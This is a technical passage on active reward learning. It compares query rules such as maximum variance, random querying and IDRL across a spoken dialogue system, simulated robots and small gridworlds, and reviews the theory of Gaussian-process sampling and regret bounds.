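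A program that decides about each conversation as it arrives has no others to compare it with, so it needs a fixed standard such as the probability threshold. Suppose that two calls end with success probabilities of 0.80 and then 0.55. If there is time for only one rating, a program with a pool can choose the second call, whose outcome is less certain. The telephone system asks about both, and if it had only one question left, it would use it on the first call. The designer cannot directly set the total number of questions, because that number depends on which calls come in.

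With a pool of rollouts, the program can also go back and ask about an old one if later ratings make the model less certain about it. The telephone system can't ask about a call after it ends, and by the time later ratings raise doubts, the policy has already learned from the predicted reward.

### Results with paid callers

Su and colleagues recruited callers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They compared their system with three others that differed only in the source of the reward:

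- The "Subj" system used the caller's rating of every conversation, right or wrong.
- The "Obj=Subj" system used a conversation only if the caller's rating agreed with the check against the assigned task.
- The "off-line RNN" system used the predictions of a recurrent network that had learned from 1,000 simulated conversations, and needed no ratings from callers.

The researchers trained three policies with each reward source, for 500 conversations per policy. They continued training to 850 conversations with the Gaussian process and the Subj system. The table gives the percentage of conversations that callers rated as successful, with one standard error.

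| Reward source | Ratings used for training | Conversations 400–500 | Conversations 500–850 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obj=Subj | One per conversation | 85.0 ± 2.1 | – |
| Off-line RNN | None | 89.0 ± 1.8 | – |
| Subj | One per conversation | 90.7 ± 1.7 | 87.1 ± 1.0 |
| Gaussian process | About 150 per policy | 91.7 ± 1.6 | 90.9 ± 0.9 |

Across the three policies, the Gaussian-process system made 454 queries in 2,550 conversations, or about one in six. Up to 50 of the roughly 150 queries per policy came from the first 50 conversations, when the threshold was higher. After that, the system queried callers in about one call in eight, or slightly more often.

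Between conversations 400 and 500, the Gaussian process, Subj and off-line RNN systems did not differ significantly. The Obj=Subj system did worse, perhaps because it discarded so many conversations. It needed about 700 to obtain 500 in which the rating and the check agreed.

From conversation 500 to 850, the Gaussian-process system did significantly better than the Subj system (p < 0.05). This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the standard errors are almost exactly what one would get by treating all 1,050 conversations as independent, but they came from only three policies per system. A single policy that did badly by chance could account for much of the 3.8-point gap. The gap opened because the Subj system's success rate fell, while the Gaussian-process system's stayed about the same.

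Su and colleagues explain in the 2018 article that callers rated every conversation, whichever system they used, so the trials did not test whether callers prefer a system that asks less often. The figure of 150 counts only the ratings selected to train the reward model. The other ratings were used to measure the success rates and check the model's predictions.

### Failures that the system rewarded as successes

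The Gaussian-process system relied on its own prediction in 2,096 conversations. Callers had rated 1,892 of them as successes and 204 as failures.

| Caller's rating | Conversations | Predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 1,892 | Almost all |
| Failure | 204 | About 106 (recall 0.52) |

About 98 of the failures, nearly half, therefore received the 20 points for success. Su and colleagues attribute this to the small share of failures in the data, which biased the model towards predicting success.

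The model was not overconfident on average. It predicted success in about 1,990 of these conversations and was wrong in 4.9% of them, well below the 15% that a threshold of 0.85 allows. Counting every unrated conversation as a success would have produced 204 errors instead of 98. But the threshold only limits the error rate among confident predictions, so the model could still miss a large share of the failures. If 90% of calls succeed, for example, a model that misses half the failures can still be right 95% of the time.

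The system has no direct way to find these errors. If a failed conversation resembles many successful ones, its estimated probability of success is above 0.85, so the system does not ask the caller. Only new kernel settings, or ratings of similar conversations that the system is less sure about, can change the prediction for later calls of the same kind.

Such errors could also teach the policy to end calls too early. A five-turn failure that the model misclassifies as a success earns 15 points instead of −5, more than a real success that takes ten turns. The success rates up to conversation 850 show no sign of this, but those trials were short.

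A designer could have the system also query callers after a small random share of the calls it is confident about. If it had done so after 5% of those 2,096 calls, it would have made about 105 more queries and found about five of the 98 errors. This would correct few rewards for the number of queries, but it would give an unbiased estimate of how often the model is wrong when it is confident, which a deployed system could not otherwise obtain.

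All these figures are calculated as if the caller's rating were always correct. Some of the 98 may have been successful calls that a careless caller rated as failures. But callers who forget part of their task tend to report a success, so some of the 1,892 successes were probably failures by the stricter check.

### Fewer questions or cleaner rewards

Su and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian process did better than Subj because its noise model reduced the effect of inconsistent ratings. They also write that active learning is "not an essential component" of their framework, though highly desirable for reducing the burden on callers. The experiment cannot separate the benefit of the noise model from that of active learning, because the systems differed both in how many ratings they used and in how they used them.

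When the system asks a caller for a rating, it gives the policy that rating as the reward, even if the rating is wrong. The noise model can correct only the rewards of conversations without a question, because those rewards are predicted from many ratings. If the system asked after every call, the policy would receive the same rewards as under Subj. Asking less often therefore protects the policy from wrong ratings, even if the calls it asks about are no better than a random selection.

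A random baseline would show how much the selection contributed. The system could ask after each call with a probability of 18%, which would give about the same number of questions. Su and colleagues did not try this with callers. They had a rating for every conversation, so without any new calls they could also have trained a second reward model on 150 randomly chosen ratings per policy and compared its errors with the first model's.

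Su's thesis compares the system to a baseline that makes what it calls random queries, but only with simulated callers. The baseline asked for a rating after every other conversation, and the simulated caller gave the wrong rating 35% of the time. The baseline's success rate levelled off, while the system with the probability threshold rose to about 93%. Su concludes that the uncertainty estimate helped to find the useful ratings.

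Another possible explanation is that the baseline did worse simply because it asked for ratings too often. It would have passed ratings to the policy after half of all calls. If 35% of ratings are wrong, a successful call earns 13 of the 20 points on average and a failed one earns 7, so the difference between them shrinks from 20 points to 6.

If the wrong ratings were spread evenly over all calls, even a perfect model would give a success rating a probability of only 0.65 after a successful call and 0.35 after a failed one. Both values lie between 0.15 and 0.85, so the system should have asked after every call and passed on more wrong ratings than the baseline did. Its better result is therefore also odd. It suggests that the model became more confident than the ratings justified and the system stopped asking, which would have kept wrong ratings from reaching the policy. The number of questions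 each system asked would help to settle this, but the thesis does not report it.

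## Robots in a corridor: maximum variance against random querying

In 2021, Lindner and colleagues compared the maximum-variance rule with random querying, giving both the same number of questions from the same pool. They used simulated robots and a few small artificial worlds, and were mainly interested in a third rule, their own Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL). The experiments with the arm, the hand, the pendulum and the callers did not include such a comparison.

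Like expected policy divergence (EPD), IDRL is designed to find a good policy rather than an accurate reward model. Lindner (2023) also draws this distinction in *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. EPD scores a question by how much the answer would change the policy, while IDRL scores it by how much the answer would help decide between two policies.

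### The return of a policy as a weighted sum

In the robot experiments, the Gaussian process predicted one reward for a whole rollout. In IDRL, it predicts the reward of each state, where a state is the agent's situation at one moment, such as its position and speed. The return of a policy π is the total reward that the policy can expect to collect:

G(π) = Σₛ w_π(s) r(s)

Here r(s) is the reward of state s, and w_π(s) is the expected number of times the policy visits it. If the designer discounts future rewards, later visits count less. The program can estimate w_π(s) by running the policy, without asking the expert.

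Under a Gaussian process, the rewards of all the states are jointly Gaussian, and any weighted sum of jointly Gaussian quantities is also Gaussian. The model's belief about a return is therefore Gaussian, and so is its belief about the difference between two returns. Write **v** for the column of differences between the visit counts of two policies, **m** for the posterior means of the rewards, and C for their posterior covariance matrix. Then G(π₁) − G(π₂) has

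mean **v**ᵀ**m** and variance **v**ᵀC**v**

A state that both policies visit equally often has a zero in **v**, so uncertainty about its reward has no effect on the comparison.

The same property lets the program learn from a rating of a whole clip. If the expert's rating is the sum of the rewards in the clip plus Gaussian noise, it equals **a**ᵀ**r** + η, where **r** is the column of state rewards, **a** counts how often each state occurs in the clip, and η is the noise. Lindner and colleagues call such a question a linear reward query and prove that the posterior is still a Gaussian process. The program therefore doesn't need the approximation that success-or-failure labels require.

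Suppose a clip passes through two states whose rewards are independent, each with variance 1, and the rating noise β is 0.1. If the expert rates the clip 2 points above the prediction, the predicted reward of each state rises by 0.95. The variance of the sum falls from 2 to 0.10, but each reward keeps a variance of 0.52. The model can now estimate the total reward of the two states well, but not how it divides between them. The errors in the two reward estimates have a strong negative correlation, which the matrix C records. Any later clip that contains only one of the states will help to separate the two rewards.

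This exactness requires the expert to rate a clip by its total reward. The model does not fit a person who gives a low rating because of one bad moment, however good the rest was.

### Choosing two policies, then a question

One could try to choose the question whose answer gives the most information about which policy is best. Lindner and colleagues reject this for two reasons. The program would have to keep track of a probability for every possible policy, which is usually impossible. It would also spend questions on telling apart policies with nearly the same return, when it hardly matters which of them the agent uses. IDRL instead works in two steps:

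1. Among a small set of plausibly optimal policies, the program finds the two whose difference in return has the largest variance.
2. It asks the question whose answer would leave the smallest variance in that difference.

The program uses Thompson sampling to find plausibly optimal policies. It draws a reward function at random from the posterior, trains an optimal policy for that function, and repeats this several times. In the experiments with Gaussian processes, Lindner and colleagues drew five policies for each question.

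The second step has a simple formula. Asking about a clip **a** reduces the variance of the difference by

( **v**ᵀC**a** )² / ( **a**ᵀC**a** + β )

The numerator is the squared covariance between the clip's total reward and the two policies' difference in return. The denominator is the predictive variance of the rating. A clip with a very uncertain rating can therefore still score zero if its reward is uncorrelated with that difference.

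When the kernel settings are fixed, the ratings affect the choice of question only through Thompson sampling, because they shift the posterior means and so change which policies are plausible.

### Collecting food: why the most uncertain item can be irrelevant

Lindner and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that collects food for a person. The robot can take only four steps, and the map contains a cherry, an apple, some corn and a pear. More food is always better, so the best route must collect the cherry and either the apple or the corn, but not the pear. The robot does not know how much the person likes each item, but it can ask for ratings.

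The published example has no numbers, so suppose that the cherry's reward has variance 4 and the rewards of the apple, the corn and the pear each have variance 1. The four rewards are independent, the apple and the corn have the same expected reward, and β is again 0.1. The return of each route has variance 4 + 1 = 5. The cherry's reward cancels in the difference between the two returns, which leaves the apple's reward minus the corn's, with variance 1 + 1 = 2.

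| Question | Posterior variance of the item | Variance of the difference after the answer | Expected gain in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry | 4 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Apple | 1 | 1.09 | 0.38 |
| Corn | 1 | 1.09 | 0.38 |
| Pear | 1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Whole route, cherry and apple | 5 | 1.80 | 0.18 |

The last column shows how much more reward the robot can expect if it chooses its route after hearing the answer than if it picks either route without asking.

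Among the four items, the maximum-variance rule picks the cherry. Its rating would reduce the variance of the cherry's reward from 4 to 0.10 and give a much better estimate of each route's value, but it would not help the robot choose a route. IDRL picks the apple or the corn. With both rated, the variance of the difference is 0.18 and the expected gain is 0.54, close to the 0.56 that perfect knowledge would bring.

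IDRL needs two questions to rate both the apple and the corn. The maximum-variance rule asks about the cherry first, which leaves the apple, the corn and the pear tied. If it breaks ties at random, it needs 3.7 questions on average. Choosing items at random takes an average of 3.3 questions without repeats and 6 with them. So the variance helps here by preventing repeated questions, which a random rule can also do by skipping items already rated.

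The result depends on what the expert can rate. If the pool contains only the two complete routes, rating one of them reduces the variance of the difference only from 2 to 1.80, because most of the uncertainty in the rating comes from the cherry. Rating the other route as well reduces it to 0.18, the same as rating the apple and the corn separately. The maximum-variance rule would also ask about both routes, because after the first rating the second route still has a variance of 1.86 and the first has only 0.10, so the two rules do equally well in this pool.

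The example also shows a weakness of Thompson sampling. If the expert rates the apple 1.5 points above the prediction, there is still a 10% chance that the corn is better. The chance that at least one of five sampled reward functions favours the corn is only about 40%. Otherwise all five policies collect the apple, no pair differs, and the program has no basis for choosing a question. Drawing more policies would make this rarer but would require more training.

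### Maximum variance as information gain

The maximum-variance rule is not an arbitrary competitor. For a Gaussian process, it chooses the question with the greatest information gain about the reward function as a whole. The information gain is the entropy of the rating before the expert gives it, minus the entropy that would remain if the program already knew the true rewards. What remains in that case is the rating noise, which is the same for every question. For a clip **a**, the information gain comes to

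½ log( 1 + **a**ᵀC**a** / β )

The information gain increases with the posterior variance of the clip's total reward, so ranking questions by either one gives the same order. Lindner and colleagues use this result to run the baseline they call information gain on the reward. If the noise differed between questions, for example because long clips were harder to rate, the program would have to divide each variance by that question's β, and the most uncertain question might no longer be the most informative.

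In the food example, rating the cherry gives 2.7 bits of information about the rewards, and rating the apple gives 1.7. The cherry's rating gives no information about the difference between the two routes, while the apple's gives 0.44 bits. The maximum-variance rule and IDRL both maximise information gain and differ only in what the information is about.

### Twenty ratings in a corridor

The largest test of the Gaussian-process version uses a straight corridor of 13 cells in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The robot starts in the leftmost cell and must reach a goal cell and stop there. Lindner and colleagues used two robots, a Swimmer made of jointed links and an Ant with legs. The true reward is 1 in the goal cell. In every other cell, it is proportional to the robot's speed towards the goal, so a robot that has passed the goal earns reward for moving back.

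The reward model has three features for each cell: the robot's speed along the corridor, its speed across the corridor, and whether it is in that cell. There are 39 features in total and the kernel is linear, so the model has to learn 39 weights. A program simulates the expert's ratings by adding up the true rewards in each clip of five time steps.

The table gives the regret after 20 questions, which is how much less true reward the learned policy earned than a policy trained on the true reward.

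| Rule | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Random querying | 11.8 | 15 |
| Maximum variance | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Expected improvement | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL | 2.4 | 2.2 |

IDRL's regret was about a fifth of random querying's on the Swimmer and about a seventh on the Ant. Maximum variance did no better than random querying, and its average regret was slightly higher.

That small disadvantage is probably not reliable, because the ranking changes between two versions of the same experiment. In the preprint of their paper, Lindner and colleagues say the Swimmer's learning curves show maximum variance and expected improvement doing better than random querying. IDRL's advantage appears in both versions.

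The number of weights helps to explain why the variance was such a poor guide. Twenty ratings give at most 20 equations for 39 unknowns, so no rule could have learned the whole reward function, and it mattered which parts were left out. Nothing in the maximum-variance rule excludes any part. Under a linear kernel, the rule favors clips with large feature totals. A clip that stays in one cell for all five steps contributes 5² = 25 to the prior variance through that cell's feature, while a clip that spends three steps in one cell and two in the next contributes only 3² + 2² = 13. The rule therefore tends to query one cell after another, including cells beyond the goal, which a robot that stops at the goal never enters.

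This agrees with what Lindner and colleagues observed. The baselines asked about all parts of the corridor roughly equally often and soon asked about clips from beyond the goal. IDRL first asked about clips near the start, where the untrained robot still was, and moved further along the corridor as the learned policy began to travel. The baselines' reward models improved quickly, as measured by comparing their weights with the true ones, but their policies did not. IDRL's policy was better, although its reward model was not necessarily more accurate.

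### How the candidate pool affected the result

The clips in the pool came from a hand-written exploration policy that moved along the entire corridor and took a random action 10% of the time. The program ran this policy 50 times and cut clips at random from the rollouts. Every rule therefore had access to the goal from the beginning. A robot that had to find its own way would not have had this access.

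It also filled the pool with clips from beyond the goal. Random querying asks about these irrelevant clips in proportion to their share of the pool. A pool taken from the rollouts of good policies would contain few of them, so both random querying and maximum variance should do better, as they do in the food example when the expert can rate only whole routes. In the 2014 and 2015 robot experiments, the pool always consisted of rollouts from the robot's own policies, so the choice among them may have mattered less than it did in the corridor.

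Some of the benefit of IDRL may therefore come from which policies it collects clips from, and the rest from how it chooses among those clips. To separate the two, one could collect clips from policies produced by the same Thompson sampling, but choose among them at random. If this did nearly as well as IDRL, IDRL's method of choosing among the clips would add little.

### The cost of training candidate policies

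IDRL saves ratings by using more computation. Training five new policies per question takes a hundred runs for 20 questions, before the final policy is trained. Lindner and colleagues found two effective shortcuts. One is to replace the candidate policies only at intervals, and the other is to continue training old candidates instead of starting from scratch.

According to the preprint, the corridor experiments took about 48 hours on a single processor, and those in small artificial worlds took less than an hour. Most of that time went to training policies. Scoring a clip requires only the matrix formula above, so the pool can be large. EPD requires training new policies for every candidate, so the researchers left it out of the corridor experiments.

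### Three small worlds where variance won, lost and made no difference

The preprint also compares the rules in three worlds small enough to solve exactly. Lindner and colleagues built each one to test whether a rule accounts for how the agent can move. The expert rated single states, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The table gives the mean regret after five questions and its standard error, over 30 runs.

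| World | Random | Maximum variance | Expected improvement | EPD | IDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 9 ± 2 | 5 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | 1.6 ± 0.7 | 1.0 ± 0.5 |
| Junction | 7 ± 2 | 13 ± 1 | 9 ± 2 | 4 ± 1 | 0 ± 0 |
| Gridworld | 13 ± 4 | 11 ± 3 | 11 ± 3 | 14 ± 3 | 3 ± 2 |

The Chain is a row of 20 states. In the first ten, the agent can only move right, and in the last ten it can move both ways. The researchers drew the rewards from the model's own prior, so its assumptions were exactly right. Maximum variance did better than random querying, although the difference was less than two standard errors. The reward changes smoothly along the row, and maximum variance spaces its questions out, while random questions often fall next to each other. Both rules waste questions on the first half of the row, where the agent has no choice to make.

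In the Junction, a row of 15 states leads to a fork with two paths of five states each. On one path, every state has a reward of 0.8. On the other, the formula in the paper gives rewards of 0.26, 0.48, 0.66, 0.81 and 0.91. Once on a path, the agent moves back and forth at random, so the path's average reward matters, and the second path averages 0.62. Choosing queries by maximum variance led to almost twice the regret of choosing them at random.

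The likely reason is that the variance is largest far from any rated state, so the rule soon queries the far ends of both paths. The values there are 0.91 on the worse path and 0.8 on the better one, which makes the worse path look better. With only five questions and a long row of other states to cover, later ratings are unlikely to correct this error. If the rule almost always led to the wrong path and random questions did so about half the time, random querying would have about half the regret of maximum variance, which matches the table. Spacing questions out is sensible when the ends of the paths resemble the rest, but here the ends were misleading.

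The Gridworld has ten by ten cells, with randomly placed walls and 20 objects. The objects come in ten types, each with its own reward between −1 and 1. The kernel treats the types as independent, so a rating of one type gives no information about the others. All unrated types therefore have the same variance, including any that walls prevent the agent from reaching. Choosing the largest variance then means picking an arbitrary unrated type. As expected, the result is close to that of random querying, with errors of 3 and 4.

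The researchers repeated these tests with 100 comparisons between pairs of states. Maximum variance had a regret of 2.0 ± 0.6 in the Chain, compared with 5 ± 1 for random querying, and the two rules tied in the other worlds. The researchers claim in the preprint that IDRL beat the baselines in all of these settings, but its regret in this version of the Chain was 2.8 ± 0.9, slightly higher than that of maximum variance.

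### Why EPD did badly in the Gridworld

EPD performed nearly as well as IDRL in the Chain but no better than random querying in the Gridworld. Lindner and colleagues blame EPD's objective, but the way they adapted EPD to these environments probably made its results worse.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is not well defined for policies that always take the same action in the same state, so the adapted version counts the states in which the old and new policies choose different actions. Suppose the agent is heading for an object worth 0.80 and learns that an object on the other side of the grid is worth 0.81. It should now turn round in most cells, so the count is high, but the gain is only 0.01 per step. The count can also include cells the agent will never enter, because an object in a walled-off region may change the best action in every cell of that region.

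The adapted version also considers only one hypothetical answer to each question, an optimistic one, so it can miss errors about the behaviour that the policy already favours. Suppose the policy chooses an object with a predicted reward of 0.5 and a variance of 0.3, and the next best object is certain to be worth 0.4. There is a 43% chance that the policy has chosen the wrong object, but an optimistic answer about that object would not change the policy, so the question's EPD is zero. The two-answer version from 2015 would also have considered a pessimistic answer, which would change the policy. IDRL would ask the question as long as Thompson sampling produced a policy for each of the two objects.

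The baselines may also have a simpler fault. The printed formula for the optimistic answer adds the variance to the mean, where one would expect the standard deviation. The printed formula for expected improvement makes the same substitution. If the software follows these formulas, neither baseline is quite the method it is named after. This does not affect the comparison between maximum variance and random querying, which uses neither formula.

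### A small gain in the driving task

In the driving task, a car shares a three-lane motorway with another car that changes lanes on a fixed course. The reward is a weighted sum of four features, such as speed and distance from the middle of the lane, plus a constant. Lindner and colleagues drew 200 sets of weights at random and computed the best drive for each. Each question was which of two of these drives was better, and the program chose the two from 100 randomly selected pairs.

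IDRL found better policies with fewer questions than the baselines, but its lead over maximum variance was small. The researchers attribute the small lead to the simplicity of the task. With so few weights, learning the whole reward function takes few more questions than learning only the part that matters for choosing a policy. The pool also contained less irrelevant material, because every drive in it was the best one for some set of weights.

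Lindner and colleagues also tried a rule called maximum regret, which compares policies that do badly by each other's reward functions. It did worse than random querying because it got stuck asking the same questions repeatedly, which cannot happen with random querying. The rule's inventors had reported better results with a different model of the expert's answers, but Lindner and colleagues could not find out why the results differed because the original code was not public.

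### A deep-network version that sometimes lost to random querying

To use IDRL on harder tasks, Lindner and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network that learns from comparisons of short clips. The last layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of features computed by the earlier layers. The program treats these features as fixed and approximates the uncertainty about the last layer's weights with a Gaussian. The two steps of IDRL then work as before.

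The code published by Lindner and colleagues includes eight standard simulated tasks, such as running, hopping and balancing a pendulum, and three rules for choosing comparisons: random, variance and IDRL. A program again played the expert and answered 1,400 comparisons per run. The researchers scaled the results so that a random policy scores 0 and one trained on the true reward scores 100, then averaged them over the tasks. They conclude that IDRL significantly outperforms earlier methods, but random querying did better on some individual tasks.

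Two aspects of the design could explain this result. First, the Gaussian approximation covers only the last layer, so the estimated variance leaves out uncertainty about the features themselves. If the network has not yet learned a feature that matters, the variance cannot reveal this, while random comparisons may happen to include the behaviour that would teach it. Second, the program scores all the candidate comparisons and takes the best ones together, without checking whether they duplicate one another. Under the paper's schedule, the first batch after training begins would contain more than a hundred comparisons, so many of them could be near-copies.

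The tuning slightly favoured IDRL. The researchers set the number of batches by testing random querying, and used that number for every rule. They then tuned how often to update the candidate policies, a setting only IDRL uses. They ran both tests on HalfCheetah, a running task that was also in the final comparison.

### Simulated experts, cheap rollouts and a single environment

Lindner and colleagues acknowledge three limitations: they used simulated experts, they assumed that rollouts are easy to collect, and they learned each reward for a single environment.

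In the Gridworld, the simulated expert's noise was 5% of the reward range. When crowdworkers rated robot clips from 0 to 10, the noise in their ratings was at least 11% of the scale, and their standards drifted. Every rule would need more ratings under those conditions. Drift could especially harm IDRL, because it estimates a difference between policies from ratings given at different times. If the expert rates the apple, then grows stricter before rating the corn, the estimated difference includes the whole change in standard.

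IDRL needs too many rollouts for most physical robots. In the deep-network version, the program trained three candidate policies in addition to the main one, each for ten million time steps, so it needed about four times as much simulated experience as random querying. A real robot hand that makes 150 attempts in an experiment cannot practise on this scale and would need a good simulator to train the candidates.

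The way IDRL saves questions restricts it to one environment. In the food example, it finishes without a rating of the cherry or the pear. If someone then removes a wall so that the robot can reach the pear, the robot has to ask again. The maximum-variance rule would eventually have covered the pear. When Daniel and colleagues reused their ratings of the cardboard box for the pestle, they relied on the reward model being accurate for a task that had not influenced the choice of questions. Asking about everything uncertain is less wasteful for a reward model that has to serve many tasks than it was in the corridor.

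## What theory says about sampling by variance and sampling at random

In the corridor, choosing clips by maximum variance did no better than choosing them at random, although each maximum-variance choice gave the most information about the reward function. Theorists have studied both methods, mostly for Bayesian optimisation. Their results show how much information a series of maximum-variance questions provides and how quickly the remaining error shrinks, if the Gaussian process has the right kernel.

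### How close greedy questions come to the best set

Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, write the information that n ratings give about the whole reward function as a sum:

I = ½ Σₜ log( 1 + σ²ₜ₋₁(oₜ) / β )

Here σ²ₜ₋₁(oₜ) is the posterior variance of the t-th outcome just before the expert rates it. At each step, the maximum-variance rule picks the outcome that makes the next term largest. This greedy method can miss the best set of n questions, but finding that set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for large pools.

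Suppose the pool contains outcomes 0, 1 and 2, the height and length scale are 1, β is 0.1, and the expert will rate two outcomes. All three outcomes start with the same variance, so the rule may pick outcome 1 first. The two ratings then give 3.20 bits of information, whichever outcome it picks second. Rating 0 and 2 would give 3.45 bits, so the greedy choice achieves 93% of the maximum.

It can never collect less than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. This guarantee relies on diminishing returns, which mathematicians call submodularity. A rating adds less information the more ratings the program already has, because extra ratings can only reduce the posterior variance. The argument goes as follows:

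1. Let I\* be the information from the best n questions and Iₜ the information after t greedy ones.
2. If the program added all n of the best questions to its own, it would have at least I\*. Together they would therefore add at least I\* − Iₜ.
3. Because of diminishing returns, n questions never add more together than the sum of what each would add alone. So at least one of them would add (I\* − Iₜ)/n or more on its own.
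4. The greedy question adds at least as much as any other single question, so each step reduces the shortfall to at most 1 − 1/n of its previous size.
5. After n questions, the shortfall is at most (1 − 1/n)ⁿ I\*, which is less than I\*/e.

For 20 questions, the guaranteed share is 64%.

The guarantee covers information about the whole function, but not information about one chosen quantity. *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes* (Krause, Singh and Guestrin, 2008) gives a counterexample. The earlier example of a clip that passes through two states is another, if only the second state's reward matters. Rating the first state alone gives no information about that reward, but rating it after the whole clip reduces the reward's variance from 0.52 to 0.16. Returns can therefore increase as well as diminish, and the guarantee does not cover IDRL, which seeks information about the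 difference between two policies.

### Why the rule prefers the edges

Krause and colleagues wanted to place a few sensors so that their readings would predict the temperature or rainfall everywhere else. The usual method was to put each new sensor where the entropy was highest. For a Gaussian, entropy increases with variance, so this is the maximum-variance rule. It tended to place sensors along the border of the area, where part of the region each sensor can measure lies outside that area.

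An outcome at the edge has rated neighbours on one side only, so its variance stays higher than in the middle. With many features, most outcomes can be near an edge. If ten features each range from 0 to 1 and outcomes fill this space evenly, 89% of the outcomes are within 0.1 of an edge.

The entropy rule counts what the program learns about the selected point itself, even if the reading says little about any other point. Krause and colleagues instead maximise the mutual information between the selected points and the unselected ones, a criterion that Caselton and Zidek proposed in 1984. The gain from adding a point y is

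½ log( variance of y given the selected points / variance of y given the other unselected points )

Both variances include the measurement noise. The numerator is large if the selected points do not yet predict y. The denominator is small if y is closely related to many unselected points. When the first question is chosen from outcomes 0, 1 and 2, the score is 0.56 bits for the middle outcome and 0.31 bits for either end, while all three tie under the maximum-variance rule.

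Krause and colleagues tested the criteria on temperatures from 46 sensors in a laboratory building and on daily rainfall in 167 regions of Washington and Oregon. Mutual information gave more accurate predictions than entropy with fewer sensors. Greedy selection is also guaranteed to reach about 63% of the best possible mutual information, minus a small error, if the grid of possible locations is fine enough. On a small problem with 16 locations and up to five sensors, the greedy placement came within 5% of the best one.

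Caselton and colleagues later argued against using mutual information because it requires an accurate model of every location, including those without a sensor. Krause and colleagues reply that modern methods can estimate such models, but they estimated their own temperature model from readings taken every 30 seconds for three days. A few dozen ratings of one reward function are far less data, so the objection is stronger for active reward learning.

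It is also sometimes right to ask about rollouts at the edge. If a feature measures the distance to a target, the best rollouts are at its lower limit. Mutual information could miss a rare but excellent rollout, because its rating would give little information about the others. If the pool in the example also contained an outcome at 6, that outcome's mutual information score would be almost zero.

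### Regret bounds for GP-UCB and maximum variance

The purpose of gathering information is to find good behaviour, and regret bounds measure that result directly. They depend on the maximum information gain Γₙ, the most information that any n ratings could give. For smooth kernels, Γₙ grows slowly with n because new ratings soon add little to what earlier ones showed.

Srinivas and colleagues bound the regret of GP-UCB, which adds a multiple κ of σ to the predicted reward. They assume that the reward function is a random draw from a Gaussian process with a known kernel, and that the noise is Gaussian with known variance. If the prior variance is at most 1 and the set of outcomes is finite, the average regret per question is, with high probability, at most

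√( 8 κₙ² Γₙ / ( n log(1 + 1/β) ) )

For a squared-exponential kernel with d features, Γₙ grows no faster than (log n)^(d+1), so the average regret tends to zero. A regret bound also holds for any fixed reward function that is smooth enough for the kernel.

In their experiments, GP-UCB worked better when they divided κ² by five. On temperature data from 46 sensors, GP-UCB and expected improvement clearly beat the other rules, which included choosing the highest variance. But this measure of regret counts every poor outcome a rule tries. A poor rollout takes the expert no more effort to rate than a good one, so there is less reason to avoid it in active reward learning.

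The more relevant measure is simple regret, which measures only how far the final choice falls short of the best one. *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits* (Vakili, Bouziani and colleagues, 2021) analyses maximum variance reduction, which asks n questions by the maximum-variance rule and then chooses the outcome with the highest posterior mean. Apart from logarithmic factors, its simple regret is at most of order √(Γₙ/n), while earlier bounds for methods such as GP-UCB were of order Γₙ/√n. No method can improve on the order √(Γₙ/n) for the common kernels.

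Vakili and colleagues assume a known kernel, a fixed reward function, and independent rating errors without heavy tails. They also assume a limit B on the function's norm, which measures its size and roughness relative to the kernel. The tighter bound is possible because the posterior variance does not depend on the ratings, so an error in one rating cannot influence the next question. This allows narrower confidence intervals than those needed to analyze GP-UCB. Vakili and colleagues caution that neither their theory nor their experiments prove the method is better in practice.

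### Random questions achieve the same order

*Random Exploration in Bayesian Optimization* (Salgia, Vakili and Zhao, 2023) proves that if a program draws n outcomes independently at random, the largest posterior variance in the region is, with high probability, at most of order βΓₙ/n. This is the same order as for the maximum-variance rule, and no choice of questions can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors.

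The kernel must again be known, its eigenvalues must shrink at a certain rate, and the random draws must be able to reach every part of the region. A pool of rollouts from a robot's current policy reaches only the behaviour that the policy produces. The distribution of the draws affects the constant in the bound, so a rarely sampled part of the region can keep the largest variance high for a long time.

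Salgia and colleagues built an optimiser on this result. It samples a batch of points at random, discards the parts of the region that almost certainly do not contain the best point, and repeats with a larger batch. They compared it with BPE, an earlier algorithm that discards regions in the same way but chooses its points by variance. On three standard test functions with two, four and six inputs, the two algorithms had comparable regret. On the six-input function, their optimiser took 1.2 seconds and BPE took 120.

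This advantage matters little when an expert gives the ratings, because computing the variance of a few hundred rollouts takes far less time than rating one. The experiments also ran for 1,000 steps, with 50 or 100 random questions in the first batch alone.

### What "same order" leaves open with 20 ratings

An order-of-magnitude result describes how the error shrinks as n grows, but leaves out constant factors. Salgia and colleagues' result also applies only above a minimum number of ratings, which depends on the kernel, the noise and the distribution of the draws. These results do not show which method is better for an expert who will give 20 ratings.

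The regret bounds are also of little use at this size. With 150 rollouts, a prior standard deviation of 1, a rating noise β of 0.1 and 90% confidence, Γ₂₀ is at least 2.65 nats, even if all the rollouts have the same reward. At that minimum, GP-UCB's bound on the average regret is 3.5, but a program that chose rollouts blindly would have an average regret of about 2.6 at most. Similarly, if B is 1, no two rewards can differ by more than 2, but the bound for maximum variance reduction is at least 2.8.

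A simple calculation is more informative. Suppose outcomes lie along a line and the expert rates 20 of them, either evenly spaced from end to end or drawn at random. The table gives the widest gap between neighboring ratings, measured in length scales, and σ at its midpoint. For random ratings, the widest gap is an average over draws.

| Length of the line | Widest gap, even | σ, even | Widest gap, random | σ, random |
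|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 length scales | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.87 | at most 0.27 |
| 20 length scales | 1.05 | 0.29 | 3.5 | 0.95 |

Random ratings leave no large region of high variance on the shorter line, but on the longer one they typically leave a gap where the model's variance is almost as high as it was before any ratings. The maximum-variance rule spaces ratings almost evenly. If it starts at one end of the longer line, it keeps halving the gaps, and the widest gap after 20 ratings is 1.25 length scales.

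These figures describe the point on the line farthest from any rating. Much of the line is closer to a randomly placed rating than that, and the gap between ratings harms the policy only if good behaviour lies in it.

### When the kernel or the noise is wrong

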